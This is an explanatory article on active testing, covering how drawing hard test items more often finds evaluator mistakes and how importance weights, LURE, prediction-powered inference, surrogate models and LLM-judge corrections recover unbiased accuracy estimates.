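# Sampling Hard Test Items to Find the Weaknesses of Human and Model Evaluators

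## What changes when hard items are drawn more often

In an evaluation, a tester gives a person or a machine a limited number of test items and counts the right answers. The items are usually drawn at random from a larger collection, so that the score estimates the score on the whole collection. Random drawing is simple, but most of the items it selects are ones that a competent test-taker gets right anyway, and each takes an expert's time to settle the correct answer or money to run the model. The tester can instead draw more of the items that the test-taker will probably get wrong. This finds more mistakes, and it can also measure accuracy with fewer items if the tester corrects the score for the uneven sampling. Without that correction, the score comes out too low.

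The *evaluator* is the person or model whose answers are being tested, such as a radiologist reading scans or a language model solving maths problems or grading essays. An *item* is one question, case or prompt, and the *pool* is the fixed set of N items from which the tester draws. *Difficulty* is the probability p that a given evaluator fails a given item. *Pool accuracy*, the share of the whole pool that the evaluator would get right, is usually the number people want. Much of the technical literature instead uses *risk*, the average loss over the pool. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, risk is one minus pool accuracy.

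*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses a typical set-up in which the pool, its correct labels and the model are all fixed, and only the choice of items is random. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) distinguishes the model's risk over all the inputs it might receive from its risk over the pool, and estimates only the second. If the pool is a poor sample of the real work, changing how items are drawn from it will not correct that.

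### A pool of 1,000 items

Suppose that an evaluator fails each of 800 easy items with probability 5% and each of 200 hard items with probability 50%. Over the whole pool we expect 800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.5 = 140 failures, so pool accuracy is 86%. (Some models always give the same answer to the same prompt. For them the percentages describe what the tester knows beforehand: that about half of the hard items will fail, but not which half.)

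A random test of 100 items contains about 20 hard ones and produces about 14 failures. Its score is right on average, but a single run can easily be off because the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

The tester now draws items with probability proportional to their difficulty, putting each item back after its draw. An item's *sampling probability* q, the chance that it is drawn next, is its difficulty divided by 140, the sum of all the difficulties.

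| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 800 | 200 |
| Difficulty p | 5% | 50% |
| Sampling probability q, random draw | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Sampling probability q, in proportion to difficulty | 0.036% | 0.357% |
| Share of all draws, random draw | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all draws, in proportion to difficulty | 29% | 71% |

A test of 100 items now produces about 37 failures instead of 14. The *uncorrected accuracy*, the share of drawn items that the evaluator got right, has an expected value of 0.714 × 50% + 0.286 × 95% = 62.9%. This is 23 points lower than before, entirely because hard items are drawn more often; the evaluator has not changed. A longer test would not remove the difference, since even ten thousand draws would only give a more precise estimate of 62.9%.

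The uncorrected score can also mislead when comparing evaluators. Suppose a second evaluator fails every item in the pool with probability 14%. Its pool accuracy is also 86%, but on the test just described it would score 86% and appear 23 points more accurate than the first. A tester who has recorded q can correct the scores by giving each result an *importance weight* of 1/(Nq), which makes the over-drawn items count for less.

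### Hard for whom

The second evaluator also shows that "hard" in this pool meant hard for the first one. Difficulty depends on both the item and the evaluator, and real data support this. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) collected answers from people and language models to 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. Native speakers gave three answers to each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right overall. All three human answers were wrong on 43 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of those 43 at its highest reasoning setting, while the older GPT-4.1 solved 31.4%.

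Difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are still related. On the 57 puzzles where every human answer was right, Sol solved 95.3% and GPT-4.1 solved 78.9%. Three human answers are also weak evidence that a puzzle is hard. If all 200 puzzles were equally difficult, all three answers would still be wrong on about 19 by chance, so some of the 43 puzzles with three wrong answers are probably not especially hard for people.

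*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used far more answers. It rated each item's difficulty solely from the recorded results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, then compared the ratings with human measures such as school grade, expert judgement and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and some changed sign from one benchmark to the next. For example, longer answers went with harder items in a set of competition maths problems (a correlation of 0.56) but with easier items in a broad set of academic questions (−0.28). Difficulty carried over much better between models. A newer family of models, whose results were not used in the ratings, did steadily worse as the rated difficulty rose.

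People have put real effort into rating the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, but *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of only −0.52 between the human rating and the average accuracy of 35 models at each level of the rating. Models tend to be less accurate at higher difficulty ratings, as expected, but the correlation is too weak for the rating to replace a measurement of difficulty.

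The same gap appears when the evaluator is a judge and failing an item means giving the wrong grade. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer grading, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with one another on a question and how well language models agreed with the human grades. The paper's plausible explanation is that people disagree where the question or the marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas models often have trouble with things like children's spelling, which teachers read easily.

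Filling a test with items that people find hard may catch a model's mistakes about as well as choosing items at random. Records of how similar models did are a better guide, although the puzzle results show how much two models from the same company can differ.

### Four purposes, four ways of drawing

People oversample hard items for different reasons, and the best way to draw depends on the reason.

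When the goal is to estimate accuracy on the whole pool, a good draw makes the corrected estimate vary as little as possible between runs. In *Active Risk Estimation*, Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) derived the sampling probabilities that achieve this for large samples under their method of correction. For the pool of 1,000, their formula gives hard items about 40% of the draws, which is twice the hard items' share of the pool but well below the 71% they get when items are drawn in proportion to difficulty. Easy items keep a large share because there are so many of them that even their low failure rate produces 40 of the 140 failures.

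Someone who wants examples of mistakes, for instance to repair a model or train staff, doesn't need a representative test. In the example pool, the obvious choice is to draw only hard items, and 100 of them would yield about 50 failures. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes this problem, which it calls active search, from active surveying, where the goal is to estimate a proportion. With one draw left, the best choice in active search is the item most likely to be a target (here, a failure), while in active surveying it is the item expected to leave the least uncertainty about the proportion.

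Even a search for failures should not always take the most likely item when more draws remain. Garnett and colleagues give an example with two linked items, which are either both targets or both non-targets, and a separate item that is somewhat more likely to be a target. Suppose the chance is 30% for the linked pair and 40% for the single item, and there are two draws. Starting with the single item finds 0.7 targets on average. Starting with one of the pair finds 0.88, because a hit guarantees that the other linked item is also a target, and after a miss the single item is still available.

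**Placing an evaluator on an ability scale.** Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school exams, puts an evaluator's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. In the simplest model, an item is most informative when the evaluator has an even chance of passing it. An item that the evaluator has a 95% chance of failing is useful for collecting failures, but it reveals as little about ability as one with a 5% chance of failure, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

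**Ranking evaluators.** To find out which of two models is better, a tester wants items on which they differ. An item that both fail does not help to rank them, however hard it is. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, derives the sampling rule that makes a statistical test most likely to detect a real difference between two models. In experiments with pairs of models, this rule picked the better one as reliably as random drawing did, with 70% to 90% less labelling. For classification, the much simpler rule of drawing at random from the items on which the two models gave different answers did about as well.

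That crude rule leaves out every item on which the models agree, so it can show which model is better but not how accurate either one is. It also requires both models' answers on the entire pool. That is fine when human labels are the main expense, as they were for Sawade and his co-authors, but it defeats the purpose when the main expense is running the models.

Test designers have to choose a purpose before they choose items, because a test drawn for one purpose can serve another badly. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that some methods that stop testing early return only a winner or a decision, without a full score.

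### Choosing training examples and choosing test items

Choosing test items so that fewer are needed to estimate performance is usually called *active testing*. It grew out of *active learning*, in which a model's developer chooses which examples to label for training. Developers often label the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. The training set then has too many difficult cases, so in principle the model learns from the wrong mixture of examples.

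Drawing hard items more often introduces a bias, but in practice this bias often does no harm. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, devised weights that remove it and examined when removing it helps. For linear regression, the weights gave better estimates from less data. For deep neural networks, they could be useless or even make the trained model worse. A flexible network fits its training examples closely, so its error on them underestimates its error on other data. Having too many hard examples raises the estimate, so the two biases partly cancel.

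Testing has no second bias to offset selection bias, because the model is fixed and the score is the result we want. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, therefore call selection bias "far more harmful for testing than it is for training". When they drew test pictures for a clothing classifier in proportion to the network's own uncertainty and took the plain average, the estimate clearly overstated the network's error and varied a good deal between runs. They add that the overstatement should be larger for overconfident models, so it may not cancel out when comparing models by their uncorrected scores.

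Training and testing also call for different items. A model learns little from a blurred photograph whose correct label is close to a coin toss, and many active learning rules avoid such photographs on purpose. They matter in a test because the evaluator will fail them about half the time, and its error rate should include those failures. Kossen and colleagues tried a popular active learning rule of this kind, which looks for uncertainty that more data could remove. It did worse at estimating the network's error than a simple rule based on total uncertainty. Data left over from active learning can't replace a proper test either, because an error rate computed on hand-picked examples can be badly wrong. Sawade and colleagues give this as one reason for drawing new test items.

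### From Monte Carlo to language models

The underlying idea, *importance sampling*, is much older than machine learning. It means drawing more often from the cases that contribute most to an answer and weighting the results to compensate. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022) traces the term to work around 1950 on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random simulation. The mathematician J. H. Curtiss reported in a footnote to a 1950 paper the statistician W. Edwards Deming's remark that survey experts had long used the method, sometimes calling it "sampling with probability in proportion to size". *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) presented it as one of three general ways to reach a given accuracy with a smaller sample.

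Sawade and colleagues applied the idea to testing trained models in 2010. In one case, a spam filter trained on older e-mail and tested on newer e-mail, 70 actively chosen labels gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. The method used the model's own confidence to find likely errors, so it worked poorly on a cruder classifier that was often wrong with high confidence. It rarely drew those confident mistakes, and plain random sampling did better.

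Kossen and colleagues addressed that weakness in 2021 by predicting errors with a *surrogate*, a second model whose blind spots may differ from those of the model under test. They also drew items without replacement, so that none was tested twice, and corrected the score with the weights from Farquhar and colleagues. For the same precision as random sampling, they needed roughly a quarter as many labels on the simpler image collections and roughly half as many on a harder collection with 100 kinds of object. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to much bigger models. According to a count by Ling and colleagues, research on cutting the cost of evaluating language models has grown rapidly since 2024.

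## Recovering the true accuracy from an uneven sample

The importance weight 1/(Nq) follows from the definition of an average. Let Lᵢ be the loss on item i (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). In the error rate of the whole pool of N items, item i contributes Lᵢ/N. In an uneven test, it is drawn with probability qᵢ, so if the tester multiplies its loss by a weight wᵢ, it contributes qᵢwᵢLᵢ per draw on average. The two contributions match when wᵢ = 1/(Nqᵢ). When all items are equally likely to be drawn, qᵢ is 1/N and every weight is 1.

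In the pool of 1,000 items, drawing in proportion to difficulty gives each easy item q = 0.05/140 and a weight of 2.8. Each hard item has q = 0.5/140 and a weight of 0.28. A test of 100 draws contains on average 71.4 hard items with 35.7 failures and 28.6 easy items with 1.43 failures. The weighted failures total 35.7 × 0.28 + 1.43 × 2.8 = 10 + 4 = 14. Over 100 draws, the error rate is again 14%, so pool accuracy is 86%, compared with an uncorrected score of 62.9%.

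The corrected estimate is right on average even if the difficulty ratings are wrong, because the weights depend only on the probabilities the tester actually used. Poor ratings do make the estimate less precise, and even good ratings don't guarantee more precision than random sampling. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as a random test of 100 items, because drawing strictly in proportion to difficulty is not the best choice of q.

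### Three ways to average the weighted results

The *plain weighted mean* adds up the weighted losses and divides by M, the number of draws:

error rate = (1/M) × Σ Lᵢ/(Nqᵢ), summed over the draws.

The estimator is unbiased for a test of any length if the tester puts each item back after drawing it, knows N and every q, and gives every item some chance of selection. Unbiased means that the estimator's average over many repetitions of the test equals the pool's error rate.

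A single run can still give conflicting estimates of accuracy. Suppose the 100 draws include 35 easy items with 2 failures and 65 hard items with 32 failures. The weighted failures add up to 2 × 2.8 + 32 × 0.28 = 14.56, so the estimated error rate is 14.6% and the accuracy is 85.4%. But the tester could equally well have weighted the right answers, and 33 × 2.8 + 33 × 0.28 = 101.64 gives an accuracy of 101.6%. Both calculations are unbiased, but they disagree because the weights add up to 100 only on average, and in this run they add up to 116.2.

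The *self-normalised mean* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws:

error rate = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The same run now gives an error rate of 14.56/116.2 = 12.5%, and weighting the right answers gives an accuracy of 87.5%, so the two add up to 100%. The result always lies between 0 and 100%. It also needs only the relative sizes of the probabilities, which helps when the tester does not know the exact size of the pool. Sawade and colleagues used this form in 2010.

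This estimate is biased in short tests. With one draw, the weight cancels out of the fraction and leaves the uncorrected result, which averages a 37.1% error rate in our pool. The bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of draws. At 100 draws it is about 0.2 points, far below the random error of nearly 4 points, so it rarely matters for tests of ordinary length.

If the items fall into a few groups, the tester can use the *stratified mean*. This takes the failure rate among the drawn items of each group and weights it by the group's share of the pool:

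error rate = Σ (N_g/N) × (failures in group g / draws from group g), summed over the groups.

For the same run, 0.8 × 2/35 + 0.2 × 32/65 = 14.4%. The surplus of easy draws does no harm here, because the formula uses the number of items that actually came from each group, whereas the importance weight uses the number expected. (One invented run cannot rank the three methods, and the 12.5% is partly bad luck.)

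The stratified mean assumes that the tester draws items at random within each group and draws at least one from every group. It allows items in a group to differ in difficulty and to be drawn without replacement. The failure rates of small or thinly sampled groups are unreliable. The tester also has to fix the groups without looking at the test results, since sorting items by whether the evaluator failed them would spoil the estimate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* mentions several earlier methods of this kind, including some that group the pool by the model's confidence and draw at random within each group.

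### Drawing each item only once

Repeat draws of an item are wasted when the evaluator would give the same answer again. In our example, 100 draws with replacement reach only about 88 different items. Drawing without replacement avoids the repeats, but it makes the plain weighted mean biased. Once an item has left the pool, the weighted result of the next draw estimates the total loss of only the remaining items.

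Farquhar and colleagues correct this in two steps. First, they add back the missing part of the total at each draw. At draw m, the weighted loss of the new item estimates the contribution of all items still in the pool, and the known losses of the earlier items, each divided by N, cover the rest. Each of these sums is an unbiased estimate, and so is their average. But this average gives early draws more weight than late ones, even when items are drawn at random and should all count equally.

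The second step evens this out and produces LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

error rate = (1/M) × Σ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N−M)/(N−m) × [1/((N−m+1)qₘ) − 1].

Here Lₘ is the loss on the item drawn at position m, and qₘ is the probability of drawing that item from the N−m+1 items still available. If items are drawn uniformly at random, qₘ is 1/(N−m+1), so the square bracket is zero and every weight is 1. If the test covers the whole pool, N−M is zero and every weight is also 1, so the estimate is the plain score on all items.

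For example, a pool might contain three passing items with loss 0 and one failing item with loss 1, so the true error rate is 0.25. The tester draws two items. On the first draw, each passing item has a probability of 0.2 and the failing item has a probability of 0.4.

- The failing item comes first with probability 0.4. Its weight is 1 + (2/3) × [1/(4 × 0.4) − 1] = 0.75. The other item adds nothing, so the estimate is 0.75/2 = 0.375.
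- A passing item comes first with probability 0.6. The remaining probabilities, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after renormalising. The failing item then comes second with probability 0.5, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 overall. Its weight is 1 + (2/2) × [1/(3 × 0.5) − 1] = 0.667, and the estimate is 0.333.
- The failing item does not come up at all with probability 0.3, and the estimate is 0.

| When the failing item comes up | Probability | Uncorrected mean | Mean with weights 1/(Nq) | LURE |
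|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| Second draw | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Not drawn | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

On average, the uncorrected mean is too high, and the estimate from ordinary importance weights, applied to sampling without replacement, is too low. Only LURE averages to the true value of 0.25 over repeated tests, though no single test returns exactly that. LURE's estimates also vary less than those from random sampling. Две random items would give 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise, a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.165 for LURE. The uncorrected mean has a standard deviation of 0.23, so here the correction both removes the bias and reduces the spread. Farquhar and colleagues show that this can happen more generally when the sampling probabilities are well chosen.

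The probabilities may change during the test. As Kossen and colleagues point out, the tester can base each qₘ on all the results so far. Each probability must not depend on the labels of items not yet drawn, and the tester has to record it when drawing the item, because it can't always be reconstructed later.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) explains a drawback of this freedom. Early in an adaptive test, estimates of where the evaluator fails are usually poor, so the sampling probabilities are poor too and some items get unsuitable weights. LURE keeps those weights to the end. Importance sampling has methods for revising weights once better probabilities are available, but most don't carry over to LURE.

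### Starting from a prediction for every item

All the estimators so far ignore the items that nobody drew. Often the tester knows something about them, for instance how earlier models did on the same questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, put this knowledge into the estimate itself. Let sⱼ be the predicted chance that the evaluator passes item j, and let z be the actual result of a drawn item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each draw gives the estimate

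accuracy = (1/N) × Σ sⱼ + (z − s)/(Nq),

and the final estimate is the average over all draws. The first term is the predicted accuracy of the whole pool. The second takes the gap between the result and the prediction for the drawn item, and weights it by 1/(Nq).

Wrong predictions do not bias the result. Each item is drawn with probability q and its gap is multiplied by 1/(Nq), so q cancels when the second term is averaged over all the items that might be drawn. That average is the pool's true accuracy minus its predicted accuracy, so adding the first term gives the true accuracy. This holds at every draw, even if the tester updates the predictions and the probabilities after each result, as long as both depend only on earlier draws.

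In the earlier run of 35 easy and 65 hard draws, good predictions of 95% for easy items and 50% for hard ones give a first term of 86%. The weighted gaps average −0.6 points, so the estimate is 85.4%. If the tester wrongly predicts 99% for every item, the first term rises to 99%, but the failures fall much further below the predictions. The weighted gaps then average −13.4 points, and the estimate is 85.6%. If every prediction is 0, the formula reduces to the plain weighted mean of right answers, which is an impossible 101.6% for this run. The predictions therefore affect how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, sometimes a lot, but not its average.

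The method is limited in practice because it needs a prediction for every question in the pool and must draw questions with replacement. Wu and colleagues tested a shortcut for avoiding repeats, which sets the probability of each used question to zero and rescales the others but leaves the formula unchanged. The formula then divides by probabilities that no longer match the draws, which biases the estimate. At moderate to large budgets, the confidence intervals missed the true accuracy far too often, and the typical error of the estimate hardly improved. Repeated draws are still a real drawback in large tests, where a version that went through the questions in a fixed order without repeats eventually gave narrower intervals than Wu and colleagues' method.

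### Trusting the predictions alone

It is tempting to drop the second term and report the average prediction. The surrogate-only estimator of Kossen and colleagues from 2022 does this in a more careful way. Its surrogate predicts the probability of each possible correct label for an item. Comparing those probabilities with the evaluator's own answer gives an expected loss, and the estimate is the average over the pool:

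error rate = (1/N) × Σ (expected loss on item i according to the surrogate).

The tester uses the labels collected during the test only to retrain the surrogate. The formula has no sampling weights, so the tester can choose items by any rule, even a fixed one such as always taking the most informative item. Improving the surrogate also revises the estimate for the whole pool at once, which avoids LURE's problem with early weights. Kossen and colleagues found this estimator consistently more accurate than LURE on image classifiers for the same number of labels.

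The drawback is that nothing corrects a surrogate that is wrong. Suppose the surrogate gives the evaluator a 2% chance of failing each easy item in our pool and a 40% chance of failing each hard one. The estimated failure rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, well below the true 14%. With the same flawed predictions, the formula of Wu and colleagues would still give estimates that average 14%. Here, more labels help only if retraining fixes the surrogate's mistake. The paper's error analysis separates three sources of error: the finite pool, a surrogate too simple to represent the truth, and training that falls short of the best the surrogate could do.

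*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* saves computation by building the surrogate once, from a few labelled examples in a prompt, and never retraining it. Without retraining, the surrogate-only estimate stays the same however many labels the tester collects. It did very well for one model on a hate speech dataset but was clearly worse than LURE in most of the other comparisons. The unbiased formulas seem the safer default for a score that other people will rely on. The surrogate-only estimate is more attractive when labels are very scarce and the tester has independent reason to trust the surrogate.

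### A cheap judge checked by a few human labels

Language models now often grade other language models' answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. Reporting the judge's score uncorrected also relies on predictions alone. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, 7,000 of them correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers but also 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 6,650 + 900 = 7,550 answers, so the measured accuracy is 75.5% instead of 70%. Grading more answers with the same judge would not reduce this error.

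The prediction-adjusted formula fits this case if the judge's grade takes the place of the prediction. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the general form. Let g be the judge's grade for an answer, h the human's grade, π the probability that the answer goes to a human, and c either 1 if it did or 0 if it did not. Then

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [gᵢ + cᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ], summed over all N answers.

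Here π is the probability that a human checks an answer at all, whereas the earlier q is the probability that an answer is drawn next. The tester decides at random, separately for each answer, whether a human checks it, and so controls the number of human checks only on average. The method of Wu and colleagues picks one item at a time and keeps to its budget exactly.

If every answer has the same π, this becomes *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a random set of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it. With 200 human checks, we expect 18 answers that the judge wrongly accepted and 7 that it wrongly rejected. The net error is 11/200, or 5.5 points, so the corrected accuracy is 75.5% − 5.5% = 70%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with about 3.2 points using only the 200 human labels.

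The tester can get a more precise estimate by sending humans more of the answers the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 answers, of which it wrongly accepts 700 and wrongly rejects 200. Among the other 8,000, it wrongly accepts 200 and wrongly rejects 150. The tester sends humans about 100 answers from each group. π is then 1/20 in the unsure group and 1/80 in the other, so a disagreement counts 20 times in the first and 80 times in the second. On average, the humans find a net excess of 25 wrongly accepted answers in the unsure group and 0.625 in the other. The average correction is therefore 25 × 20 + 0.625 × 80 = 550 answers, the same 5.5 points as before, but the standard error falls to about 2.2 points.

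This gain depends on the judge being more uncertain where it is more likely to be wrong. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that active inference can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, and they propose learning the labelling rule from data instead of relying on the scores directly. In our example, if the judge were confidently wrong, the sample would contain rare disagreements that each count for 80 answers.

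The *Rogan–Gladen* correction, from medical testing, is an older alternative to prediction-powered inference. It uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers (here 95%) and how often it rejects wrong ones (70%). The true accuracy is then (0.755 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 70%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference. Dividing by a number below 1 (here 0.65) magnifies the random errors in the estimated rates. For our 200 random checks, their formulas give Rogan–Gladen a standard error of 3.4 points, slightly larger than if we ignored the judge.

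Chen and colleagues also examine a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ. With λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best value in our example is about 0.72, which brings the standard error to 2.4 points. They show that when grades are right-or-wrong and the items for human checking are chosen at random, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as any method of this kind can be.

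*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that these estimators closely resemble augmented inverse probability weighting, a method for data with missing values. Here the missing values are the human grades that nobody collected.

The expensive rater can also be automatic. Wu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Angelopoulos and co-authors that uses active inference to reduce the cost of rating model outputs, with a strong automatic rater as the standard. That method treats the benchmark questions as random draws from a larger population and estimates expected accuracy across that population, whereas Wu and colleagues estimate accuracy on the fixed pool. Both methods correct the score toward what the expensive rater would give, so any systematic mistakes that rater makes will also affect the corrected score.

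### Items that can never be drawn

All the sampling formulas require every item to have some chance of selection. Suppose a tester draws only from the 200 hard items, each with probability 1/200, and later wants the accuracy on the whole 1,000-item pool. Each drawn item has an importance weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.005) = 0.2, and half of the drawn items fail, so the plain weighted mean gives an error rate of 10%. This is 4 points too low because it omits the 40 failures among the easy items. Farquhar and colleagues show that LURE is too low by the same amount, which equals the summed losses of the excluded items divided by N.

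The other formulas also go wrong. The self-normalised mean gives 50% because its equal weights cancel. The stratified mean cannot be calculated because it has no failure rate for the easy group. The prediction-adjusted estimate can be calculated, but it relies entirely on prediction for the easy items. If the tester predicts a 2% failure rate for them when the true rate is 5%, the estimated error rate is 11.6%, and drawing more hard items will not reveal the mistake.

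Giving an item zero probability of being sampled is harmless in principle if the evaluator is certain to pass it, because the item adds nothing to the error rate. Zrnic and Candès similarly observe that ideally no one would collect a label for an item whose prediction is exactly right. But a tester who already knew which items these were would have little need for the test.

Zero probabilities arise easily in practice. Taking the 100 highest-ranked items gives every other item no chance of selection. Discarding items after the draw, say because the model ran out of time on them, has a similar effect, since those items can never count. To avoid zeros with a fixed ranking, Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into probabilities that are all above zero, or following the ranking on most draws and picking an item at random on the rest.

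## Predicting which items an evaluator will fail

To draw hard items more often, a tester needs to estimate each item's difficulty before seeing the result. Poor estimates waste draws even when the tester corrects the score for the uneven sampling. Ranking the items correctly matters separately from predicting their failure rates accurately. If a tester draws items in proportion to predicted difficulty, doubling every prediction changes nothing, but ranking them wrongly makes the tester draw easier items too often.

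### The evaluator's own confidence

Many models assign a probability to each possible answer. The simplest estimate of difficulty is one minus the probability of the model's answer, so an answer with a probability of 97% gets a predicted difficulty of 3%. This requires one model run per item and no labels, so it suits tests where labeling is the main expense.

This estimate is weak because the same knowledge produces both the model's answer and its confidence. Suppose a model's training data repeated a common misconception, and the model now puts 97% on the wrong option. The predicted difficulty is again 3%, the same as for a question the model can answer. A tester who relies on this estimate will rarely draw the model's confident errors, and the few that are drawn will distort the score. In the pool of 1,000 items, where the difficulties add up to 140, an item with a predicted difficulty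 of 0.1% has an importance weight of 140. If it comes up once in 100 draws and the model fails it, that failure adds 140 percentage points to the plain weighted error rate.

Written answers pose another problem because the model's probabilities are for tokens (words or pieces of words), not whole answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* tried averaging the uncertainty over all the tokens in a smaller model's answers. Sampling by this measure and correcting with LURE did no better than random sampling. The paper gives two reasons. Different wordings of the same answer raise token uncertainty even when the meaning is settled, and overconfident models have such low uncertainty almost everywhere that the measure barely distinguishes between items.

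Human evaluators can also say how sure they are, but usually only after reading the item and working out an answer, when the tester has already used their time. Their confidence can still help decide which answers an expert should check.

### Disagreement with a surrogate

The tester can instead use a surrogate, a second model, to judge the evaluator's answer. For right-or-wrong scoring, the expected loss is simply

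predicted difficulty = 1 − (surrogate's probability for the evaluator's answer).

A surrogate helps to the extent that it doesn't share the evaluator's mistakes. If it assigns the misconception above a probability of only 30%, the predicted difficulty rises from 3% to 70%. A copy of the evaluator would leave the prediction at 3%, because the formula would then depend only on the evaluator's own confidence.

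One reason to choose a surrogate from another model family is that it is less likely to share the evaluator's misconceptions, since models from one developer often have similar training data and methods. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* found that Google's small Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, was a particularly efficient surrogate for Meta's Llama 2 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper attributes this to the difference between the families. However, Gemma 3 is also newer than Llama 2 and about as capable as the larger Llama models on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different family and how much from using a more capable model.

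The formula requires the evaluator's answer to every item in the pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing* describes two alternatives for when running the evaluator is the main expense:

- If nobody knows the correct answers yet, the tester can use the surrogate's own uncertainty. This finds items that are hard for the surrogate, and the tester has to hope that they are hard for the evaluator too.
- If the correct answers are already on file, as in most published benchmarks, the tester can use the surrogate's actual loss on each item. This at least catches the surrogate's confident errors.

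A surrogate that is too weak for the task predicts poorly, as happened in the hardest MMLU comparison. A strong surrogate can also fail when the answer key is wrong. In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was both surrogate and evaluator on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and active testing did badly. The researchers found that 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest model loss had the wrong label. Removing high-loss sentences from the pool solved the problem. The failure may have happened because the surrogate and evaluator agreed on the right answer, which made the predicted difficulty very low, and the wrong label then turned that answer into a heavily weighted failure. The smaller 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well on the same task without filtering.

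### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model's answers vary from run to run, a tester can ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. *Self-consistency* is the share of answers that match the most common one. *Semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning, so that "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" count as one, and then measures how widely they spread over the groups:

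semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c), summed over the meanings c,

where P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. It is zero if all answers mean the same thing.

Suppose a model answers a maths question ten times and gives 12 seven times, 15 twice and 18 once. Self-consistency is 0.7 and semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.80. On another question, seven answers agree and the other three all differ from one another. Self-consistency is again 0.7, but semantic entropy rises to 0.94.

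*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* samples ten answers per question from a surrogate model that takes little compute. It groups the questions by semantic entropy and uses the average self-consistency in each group as a proxy for the evaluator's pass rate. Semantic entropy does not count different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty, but setting LURE's probabilities with it instead of token uncertainty still did not beat random sampling. The paper attributes this to questions that are easy for the surrogate but hard for the evaluator, which LURE gives very large weights. The method did work with a stratified mean, which weights all drawn questions in a group equally.

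Like self-consistency, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have a self-consistency of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0. Grouping answers by meaning is straightforward only when a program can extract a definite answer, such as a number or an option letter. The paper's experiments all used questions of that kind. For an essay or a piece of advice, a person or a model has to judge which answers mean the same thing, and those judgements add errors.

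### Reading difficulty from hidden states

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers, its *hidden states*, before it writes the first word of its answer. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2025) trains a small two-layer network to predict from these numbers how good the finished answer would be. During training, the model answers questions with known solutions. The network's prediction after each token is adjusted towards its prediction one token later, and its last prediction is adjusted towards the answer's actual score. Once trained, the network needs only the hidden state at the end of the question, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

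Zhu and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model got it right in three separate attempts, and as hard otherwise. They compared their method with several others on six sets of questions, some with pictures. The table gives the chance that a method ranks a random hard question above a random easy one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell shows the lowest and highest result across the six sets.

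| Source of the prediction | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates the question's difficulty in words | 45–52% | 38–60% |
| Another language model rates the question | 42–55% | 38–68% |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | 57–81% | 51–60% |
| Hidden states | 67–94% | 68–92% |

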